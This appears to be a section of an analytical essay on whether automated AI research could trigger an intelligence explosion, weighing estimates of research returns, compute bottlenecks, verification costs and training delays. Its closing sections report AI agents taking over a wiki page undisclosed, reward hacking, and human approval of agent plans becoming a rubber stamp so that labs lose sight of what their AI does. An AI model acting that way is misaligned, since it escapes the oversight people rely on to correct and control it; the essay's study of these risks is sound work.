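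The starting pace can matter more than r. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by the useful research labour it provides, has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold initial speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days. They also halve the exponent on AI labour from 0.6 to 0.3, because experiments need compute as well as researchers. The smaller exponent makes the pace change more slowly from one doubling to the next. Ten doublings would then take 98 days if r stayed at 1.2, or 146 days if it stayed at 0.8.

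A big enough initial jump could produce a fast take-off even if r is below 1 and progress slows from the first day. For the first few months after full automation, the size of the jump may matter more than whether r exceeds 1, which is the focus of much of the debate.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

A lab can make each discovery only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from, both of which brought large gains using few resources. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, farming and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

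For the US economy as a whole, r seems far below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an earlier estimate of 0.32 and gives 0.25 as its own. At 0.25, research effort has to double four times for productivity to double once. If r were that low for AI research, removing the people from it would bring a burst of progress that soon faded.

A speed-up looks more likely in software. The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. If a field's software efficiency doubles 1.4 times while its number of researchers doubles once, r is 1.4.

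*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) takes its most detailed data from Stockfish, a leading free chess program with a public record of its improvements. Stockfish's developers measure how much each change strengthens its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, but the true value could be above it.

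Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. All four central estimates are above 1, but each relies on a single figure for the average rate of progress, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which can mislead if the count leaves out a neighbouring field that supplied important ideas. Erdil and colleagues add that often no measure of effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Since effort surely makes some difference, the data must be poor.

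Davidson and Houlden reach their own estimate in six steps:

1. They start from 1.4, Epoch AI's figure for how efficiently researchers can train computer vision models.
2. They double it to 2.8, because a lab can use more efficient training to make a more capable model.
3. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools.
4. They lower it to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing.
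5. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick up easy improvements that work only on ever larger hardware.
6. They lower it to 1.2, because returns should get worse as software nears its limits.

The result depends heavily on judgment. Without the doubling in the second step, it would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden recognise this and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a quick slowdown to a very steep acceleration.

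The number of AI researchers that a lab can run depends on the compute needed to use a model, but most other estimates are based on the compute needed to train one. Tadepalli's estimate is closer to what the feedback model needs because it relies mainly on the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. He combines this with three estimates based on training and concludes that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading labs have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates is 1.07.

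Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give higher figures, including 1.89 for language models. They also find that counting compute as an input to research cuts the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1. (Whether compute would really hold research back that much is a separate dispute.)

| Source | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
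| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to use language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An earlier Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4, according to Tadepalli's comparison. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, has a default of 1.25.

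The estimates cluster around 1, but they are not fully independent, because Davidson and Houlden's estimate and the default in *GATE* both start from Epoch AI's work. Nearly all the data also come from years when labs were rapidly adding chips. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. The estimates therefore don't settle whether each improvement would make up for the growing difficulty of the next, which Good's argument also left open.

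### How fast the pace could rise

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the more favourable estimates held. They average the results for the three fields Ho and Whitfill studied, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, so a year's worth at today's pace would then take five weeks.

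A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, while the usual assumption is that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If we keep r at about 1.4 but set λ to 0.6, the tenfold rise takes about 37 months, so two forecasters can agree on r and still disagree by years about when it will happen. The rise also requires software to become about a million times as good, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation, so progress is much more likely to reach a limit first.

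The calculation also doesn't include an initial jump in speed. Chan and colleagues base the 4.5 months for the first doubling on recent progress, made mostly by human researchers with AI's help. If full automation greatly shortened that doubling, everything after it would come sooner too.

### When more copies are no substitute for better ones

In the feedback model, doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling how good each one is. Tadepalli objects that this can't be right. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, but probably no number would.

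Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, a lab gets a huge supply of AI programmers waiting for the same few people to make decisions. AI can do more kinds of work if only capability improves, but the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks. For the acceleration to last, both must improve fast enough.

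His central estimates suggest they do. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 in the table, barely above the threshold of 1, and the equivalent figure for capability is 3.45. When he ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could narrow the uncertainty considerably.

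The figure for capability may be too optimistic. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizon and how long people take to do the 96 tasks in METR's tests. He concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This assumes that longer tasks are harder. But a researcher may need only a minute to see that an experiment is pointless, and AI agents have done badly at this kind of judgment. If the last tasks that need people are short and difficult, a longer time horizon won't automate them.

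In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over all the research, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks quickly enough, because the limit on progress keeps rising before progress reaches it. The human share could shrink that quickly while a lab still needs a few people, so stage three may be less of a turning point than the three-stage account suggests.

### A reproduction number for AI research

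In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026, Mikhail Burtsev describes the same balance with something like the reproduction number of a disease. An outbreak grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In the same way, a gain in AI's research ability grows over successive rounds if it leads to a larger gain in the next one. Burtsev's reproduction number is

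R = χa / σ

In the formula R = aχ/σ, a is how much a gain in AI's ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If half the benefit gets through, R is 0.75 and the gain fades. If the lab gets better at checking and using its AI's ideas, so that 80% gets through, R is 1.2 and the gain grows.

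Removing people from an AI lab raises R only if they were holding back more good work than they were rescuing. R could fall if bad results went unnoticed and made the next model worse.

R equals r if we measure ability by the logarithm of A in the feedback model, because the numerator χa then becomes λ and σ becomes β. Burtsev's version adds the delay before a gain becomes useful. If R is 2 and each new model takes six months, the extra ability that comes from a gain can double at most once every six months, however much research the lab does in between. More staff or chips would speed up progress, but in the simplest version of the model they wouldn't change R.

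It also allows for gains that spread between labs. Suppose each of two labs has an R of 0.7 from its own work, and the other lab's discoveries add 0.4, for a combined R of 1.1. The industry could enter an intelligence explosion even though no lab could start one alone, and a lab that measured only its own feedback would not detect this.

Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback and one case without any. He set human-level AI to arrive in 24 years in the case without feedback, in line with older expert surveys. That timeline now looks very slow, so the differences between the cases are more useful than the dates.

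| Feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak (R always below 1) | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate (R briefly just above 1) | 13 | 12 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback shortens the wait between human-level AI and superintelligence far more than the wait for human-level AI, because it has had longer to build up. Two scenarios in which human-level AI arrives only four years apart can therefore differ by years in how much warning people get before superintelligence. In the weak case, feedback saves decades without ever becoming self-amplifying. However, Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured which is closest to the truth.

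### What must eventually stop the growth

The singular point in these models can't be real, because nothing in a laboratory becomes infinite. Some problems have to be solved in order, and a chip can do only so many operations a second. Davidson and Houlden note that no software could ever make a basic calculator think as well as a top expert. As software approaches the best possible, improvements must become harder to find until r falls below 1.

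They try to estimate how far away that limit is. They estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, which would make it about 10,000 times less efficient than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

The human brain is probably not the limit of learning efficiency either. People spend only a small part of their lives studying their own field, often from poor explanations, and evolution had to build the brain out of slow cells that fit inside a skull. Davidson and Houlden guess that removing such constraints could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 6 to 16. They acknowledge that these gains would be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI's data show that the training efficiency of a model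 like GPT-2 improved about 100-fold in three years, or only two orders of magnitude.

In their simulations, r falls steadily to zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 factors of ten away, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, when software is about 70 times as good. Progress then slows, though it may still be much faster than today's. If r starts at 2, it stays above 1 until software is about 300,000 times as good.

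Taking all this into account, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten or more years into one. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. They give about a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, which would be a fast take-off if it took AI far beyond human researchers. They think 30 years of progress in one year won't happen without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

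These forecasts assume that people never pause the process to check what the AI is doing, and that the lab gets no more chips. They also depend heavily on the assumed distance to the limit, which Davidson and Houlden single out as especially shaky.

The time needed to produce each new model would also rule out a singular point unless it shrank towards zero, as Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If every generation takes at least a month, there is no singular point, however large each improvement is. Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating for ever without reaching a singular point. For instance, if the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of A, software improves faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The singular points in the earlier table therefore depend partly on the form of the equation, for which there is little direct evidence.

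*From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describes the likely result as an S-shaped curve, in which growth accelerates and then levels off. Nobody knows when the levelling off would begin. Burtsev points out that a new kind of AI could raise the limit and start another round of acceleration.

A limit is therefore not very reassuring by itself. Ord observes that such a curve may follow the explosive model only briefly and still cover an enormous range of ability before it flattens. If the limit is a million times beyond the software that first makes human researchers unnecessary, growth will stop only after AI has far surpassed them.

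## What could keep progress slow even without humans?

A lab that no longer needed human researchers would still need chips for experiments, time for training runs, useful data and reliable ways to check results. A shortage of chips is the most serious objection to a fast take-off driven by software alone, but nobody has measured its likely effect well. Most of the other limits would delay acceleration without preventing it.

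### Compute for experiments

Suppose a lab's AI researchers suddenly produce a hundred times as many ideas, but the lab has the same chips to test them on. Nearly all the new ideas will wait in a queue if each one needs a large experiment, but the lab will speed up a great deal if careful thought can replace most of the experiments.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. For research labour L and compute C, a simple version is

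output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as with taxis and taxi drivers. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra labour makes up for a shortage of chips.

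If C stays at 1 and ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to 2/(1 + 1/L). As labour L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero, so output approaches 2 but never reaches it. If ρ is −0.25, the limit is (½)^(−4), or 16.

| Elasticity | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
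| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the quality and number of AI researchers hardly matter. At 0.8, they could at best do a year's research in just over three weeks, and even a thousandfold increase in labour would get them only about halfway to that limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put a function of this kind into the feedback model. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, progress can accelerate, but r has to be higher. With weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, r must exceed about 1.8 instead of 1. Most central estimates of r are lower, though some already allow for compute.

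Any elasticity below 1 rules out a lasting intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but it may not rule out a fast take-off. At an elasticity of 0.9, the formula allows research output to rise 512-fold before it levels off, and a lab might far exceed human ability well before then.

### What lab budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest they can easily replace one with the other.

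On this reading the elasticity is 2.58, meaning that each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the labs' compute per employee rose about sixfold. An elasticity that high would mean a shortage of chips alone couldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

However, the labs' models were also growing, and an experiment may have to be fairly large to reveal anything useful about a very large model. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its biggest models. The models grew so quickly that, even with cheaper chips, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help unless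 the lab can also run more large experiments.

The two versions use the same data but reach nearly opposite conclusions, because one assumes that labs need chips and the other assumes that they need frontier-sized experiments. The data are too poor to show which assumption is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute in most of those years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this fixed ratio determines the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

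The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, broadly defined. That is a ratio of nine to one, compared with Whitfill and Wu's one to three.

The high estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. In the formula above, 0.89 would still allow research output to rise more than 300-fold.

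Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group of economists, which calls the pair's findings inconclusive. The group would like labs to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even rough answers from several labs would probably be better evidence than the current data.

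### Better experiments on the same chips

The usual reply to the compute objection is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, 680 of the 700 experiments brought no improvement. An agent that predicted half of those failures and skipped them would have found improvements almost twice as fast on the same chips. With perfect foresight it would have been 35 times as fast. Better choices could therefore speed up progress a great deal, but only until no experiments are wasted.

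Today's agents are far from having such foresight. In Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method, both models used compute on nearly identical runs. This is weak evidence about later systems, because any system that could replace human researchers would need much better research judgment.

Better researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size always carried over, researchers could replace one full-sized experiment with a thousand small ones using the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that people already rely on small experiments, so this possibility changes the outlook only if AI becomes better than people at extrapolating from them.

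Some methods help much more in large models than in small ones, which makes it hard to extrapolate from small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model handles each piece of text. He supposes, using invented figures, that it makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab that tested it only on small models might well discard it.

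Methods that help more at larger scale also make past progress a poor guide to progress on a fixed supply of chips. Labs have usually trained bigger models after discovering a method, which makes the discovery look more valuable. In Davidson's illustration, a company's 2026 methods seem 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods when compared at the larger scale of 2026, but only 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of 2025.

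Davidson expects the real distortion to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before they have scaled up much. But estimates of r are so close to 1 that even a small distortion could matter. With his invented numbers, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, turning an acceleration into a slowdown.

### How much has progress depended on compute?

New figures from Anthropic seem at first to weaken the compute objection. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its internal measurements in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan writes that most of the growth in ability over the past few years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26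 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Although his figures show that a lab can make a leading model without an enormous final training run, the lab may need many chips to discover how to do so.

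Outside estimates have the same ambiguity. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* notes. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If both rates held, the combined effect would equal a 24-fold increase in compute each year, with better methods accounting for slightly more than half of that growth. But researchers found those methods while labs were rapidly adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock. Nobody has observed what happens to algorithmic progress when the stock stays fixed.

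Extra chips may also explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI's help with research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that AI's share falls below half if the company added research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI.

His calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies research labour by four and the chips stay the same, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If the lab also has four times the compute, progress becomes four times as fast. On this account, the same AI would have achieved much less on fixed chips, the case that the argument for a software-only explosion concerns.

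The exact split is uncertain because it depends partly on how much research compute Anthropic added. Anthropic now thinks frontier labs should publish how they allocate compute, among other measurements, and regular figures from several labs would help. About half of Tadepalli's simulations produced an intelligence explosion, but he states that his model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so they don't resolve the question either.

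### Training time, chips and customers

Even an AI that thought instantly would have to wait for its successor to train. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include Anthropic's latest unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, each better than the last. New versions therefore now arrive one or two months apart, which gives some idea of the wait.

Suppose each generation takes 30 days of research and 45 days of training. If AI makes the research 100 times as fast, the cycle falls from 75 days to just over 45. New models appear only about 1.7 times as often, although each can include far more discoveries. Progress could still accelerate through these bigger jumps, but Ord's work shows that it would have no singular point.

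A lab could also shorten the runs. Halving a 60-day run saves 30 days but gives up half the compute. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, better methods take about four and a half months to make up that loss, so the lab would do better to wait for the full run. If methods improved ten times as fast, they would make up the loss in about two weeks, and the shorter run would be worthwhile. Labs could therefore shorten training when rapid progress would otherwise make it a more serious bottleneck, although some delay always remains.

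The supply of chips is harder to speed up. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the amount of compute a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on compute about 2.5-fold. A software breakthrough in March won't give a lab many more chips by June, because chips, data centres and power supplies take time to build.

AI researchers and their experiments compete for a lab's existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that runs a coding agent can't test the agent's ideas at the same time. A lab with millions of AI researchers might therefore run only some of them and use the remaining chips for experiments.

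Customers compete with AI research for a lab's chips. The estimate that a lab could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers assumes that customers use none of its compute. If customers took half of OpenAI's compute, there would still be enough for 10 million, so they would be a minor obstacle at first. A lab could also stop serving customers for a few months, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the next generation of chips, and investors might not cover the difference for long.

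People might also refuse to give AI systems the resources. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that labs will always have internal politics about who gets compute and which projects to back. He thinks companies are unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of chips for AI systems to use entirely on their own. Lambert calls this a fairly small source of friction in itself. A company could also reverse this decision if a rival gained an advantage by trusting its AI more.

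### Data and goals that nobody can score

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a program can check its answers. Many other abilities depend on information from outside the lab. To learn whether a new drug or a sales strategy works, for example, someone has to try it and wait for the results, however many AI researchers are working on it.

Cunningham and colleagues account for this by distinguishing narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow ability has to feed back into research, so an AI could become extremely good at improving training methods while remaining a mediocre manager or biologist. A shortage of real-world data is therefore a better argument against superintelligence in every field than against RSI. The shortage would also threaten RSI if research judgment can't be learned from automatic scores either,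 and agents' failures in open-ended research suggest that this may be the case.

Lambert objects that a lab can improve its scores without getting a more useful model. Pretraining loss is a good test of this. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training, and it is an easy target for automated research because a program can calculate it. A METR analysis published in November, as reported by 机器之心, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as before. The company's scores on a broad index of ability had not accelerated nearly as much.

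A lower loss doesn't always mean a better finished model, either. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index, while o3 scored 149. The later phase of training more than made up for o3's higher loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but both examples show that a lab can improve one measure ten times faster and still get much less than a tenfold speedup in what it wants.

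AI might overcome a shortage of data by making its own. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that models could learn from the results of their actions in simulations and in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case models would get more out of a fixed supply each year.

Tasks that AI creates for its own training are useful only if they are scored well, however. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that intense training on a reward with even one flaw can teach a model to misbehave or chase scores. If AI produced a million such environments, it would also have to find their flaws. Limits on data are therefore likely to slow progress outside mathematics, programming and similar fields, but the evidence doesn't show that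 they would stop AI from improving at AI research.

### The cost of checking results

Automated research produces so many ideas that even a fairly accurate test can let through mostly bad ones. Suppose agents try 1,000 changes to a training recipe and 30 of them help, which is close to the success rate in autoresearch. The test passes all 30, but it also passes 5% of the useless changes by chance. That adds about 48 useless changes to the 30 good ones, so most of the approved changes don't help.

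A second independent test would remove nearly all the false ones. The lab would have to repeat only 78 experiments instead of 1,000, which takes little computing time when each one runs for five minutes on one chip. Repeating tests becomes expensive when a change must work in a full-sized model and each test costs millions of dollars. Repetition also doesn't help if the test itself is flawed, because a change that exploits a mistake in the grading will pass every time.

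Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work more when results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, than when they take many, such as redesigning a model's basic structure. They warn that this could produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units of compute to 50.5. That nearly doubles overall efficiency, but further work on the same process can save at most another 0.5 units.

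Easy improvements can also run out. If code already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical performance, a perfect version would run only twice as fast. Much of Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up in a coding test may have come from removing waste, so such gains could end quickly.

Whether verification remains a bottleneck depends on whether AI gets better at it as fast as it gets better at producing ideas. It might, since a model that designs good experiments should also be useful for finding mistakes in them. But a lab would have to confirm that its AI reviewer was improving, and the most important mistakes are those that both the reviewer and the researcher overlook. Slow checking would delay progress, and bad checking could stop it if each generation passed on errors that outweighed the benefits of its discoveries.

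### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert accepts that AI now helps to improve AI, but expects friction to use up a growing share of the benefit. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" and thinks progress will in hindsight look closer to a straight line than an exponential. He made the argument soon after Karpathy released autoresearch. He still predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step.

Lambert's main reason is that frontier models are becoming more complex. An agent can improve one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later phase of training comes from getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. A lab with 20 new methods has 190 pairs of methods that might interfere with each other, and a lab with 200 has 19,900 pairs, too many to test at full size.

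Lambert also expects diminishing returns from extra agents. A researcher gets a lot of help from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for them every day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. Lambert sees a broader pattern in the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The passage Lambert quotes also mentions a study in which patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900.

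Some of these arguments are weaker once people are no longer needed. A person's inability to supervise 300 agents doesn't limit a lab where AI chooses the tasks, although Lambert thinks AI managers will run into the same problem. Copies do tend to duplicate each other's work, and new ideas do get harder to find, but the feedback model already includes these effects as λ and β, so subtracting them again from an estimate of r would count them twice. Patents are also a crude measure, because one patent may be worth far more than a thousand others.

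His argument about complexity is the strongest part of his case, because no one can tell from past data how hard it will be to combine methods that don't exist yet. Evidence from small systems is mildly encouraging for automated research. Karpathy's 20 improvements worked together, and AIDE² simplified its research agent by cutting its prompts to a small fraction of their former length. But both systems are far simpler than a frontier lab's training process.

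Lambert also doubts that optimising current methods will produce the next fundamentally new one, such as a way for models to keep learning after release. If he is right, automation could speed up each phase of progress without removing the long waits between phases. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is consistent with both his view and a coming explosion, because a single large gain followed by a slowdown would look the same at this point as the start of an explosion.

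### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They then asked how much each point raises the productivity of AI research.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but it would have to make research twice as productive to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be, though they think it is getting stronger.

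The conclusion depends heavily on Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies an r of 1. If efficiency has instead been growing sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the required figure falls from 15% to about 9%, which matches the estimated present figure. With tenfold growth, the highest estimate they list, it falls to about 7%. But research effort may also have more than tripled each year, especially since labs began to run so many agents, which would raise the required figure again. The calculation is most useful for identifying what labs need to measure.

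The 9% could also fall later. If agents produce so many ideas that experiments become the main bottleneck, a better model will add less to research than it does now.

### When AI also builds chips

These objections assume that AI improves only software. If AI also helped to design chips, build factories and generate power, C in the production function would grow along with L. Doubling both inputs doubles output at any elasticity, so progress would be limited by the speed of construction rather than by a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

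Cunningham and colleagues add these wider loops to their model. Better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. Progress can accelerate if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, even if no single loop exceeds 1. By their rough estimate, the software loop contributes about 0.6, so the others would have to contribute more than about 0.4.

Ege Erdil doubts that better AI can keep accelerating research without more chips and outside data. He expects that AI would have to take over a large part of ordinary work before its own development could accelerate dramatically, because AI labs depend on the wider economy for equipment, electricity and experience of real work, and so can't outpace it for long. The futurist Ramez Naam, who predicted the solar and battery revolutions early, is also sceptical of a fast take-off in *Where’s the “intelligence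 explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

The economic loop still seems weak in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But the loop is much faster for AI companies. Their revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and investors give them even more to spend. A lab could therefore get many more chips long before AI had transformed most other businesses.

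Erdil argues that AI must spread through the economy before it can accelerate AI research. This follows only if labour is a poor substitute for compute in research. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is close to zero, Erdil is probably right. If it is 2.58, a lab could accelerate its research with the chips it already had, and broad automation might come afterwards. The best available data are consistent with both values.

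| Limit | Effect if AI improves only software | Effect once AI also improves chips and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Prevents lasting acceleration if the elasticity is below 1, though possibly after a very large burst | Eases as fast as new chips arrive |
| Length of training runs | Delays each generation and rules out a singular point | Extra chips shorten some runs, but a delay remains |
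| Chip supply and customers | Limits how many AI researchers and experiments a lab can run | Eases at the speed of construction |
| Data from outside the lab | Could confine rapid progress to fields with automatic scores | Eases as AI does more real work, but some results still take years |
| Checking results | Delays progress, or stops it if errors build up | Remains, although more chips allow more tests |
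| Complexity | Delays progress by a growing amount | Remains, and may spread to chip design |

The need for more chips can also slow progress, since a new chip factory usually takes years to build. An acceleration that had to wait for new factories could still transform the world, but it would probably not count as a fast take-off, at least in its early stages.

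## How would anyone know that the last stage had begun?

Outsiders probably wouldn't know at first, and even the lab might be unsure. Stage three begins when AI research no longer needs people, but the change need not be visible. The same researchers may still come to work and approve the same kinds of plans. The leading companies have set thresholds for AI research ability, but their models could cross some of these while people were still necessary.

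### Why the change could stay hidden

Researchers at frontier labs often use new models in their own work before the public can. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It warns that research could speed up enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the company's AI systems begin to operate outside it.

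Suppose a lab releases each model two months after its staff start using it. At today's pace, the public is two months of progress behind. If research becomes six times as fast, the same delay leaves the public a year of progress behind, measured at today's pace. A company may also keep its best model to itself for longer, either because it relies on automated research to stay ahead or because it holds back releases for safety, as Anthropic did in November.

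Companies also choose what to publish. Toner and colleagues point out that good records take effort to collect, that details may help rivals, and that a company may select figures that appeal to investors. Companies can also keep bad news private. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

The company may lose track of what its AI is doing. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. In Anthropic's June essay, an employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

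### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose a lab's agents submit 400 research plans a month, and a manager approves 396 of them, spending about 40 seconds on each. The approval record would look the same whether the plans were excellent or she had stopped reading them.

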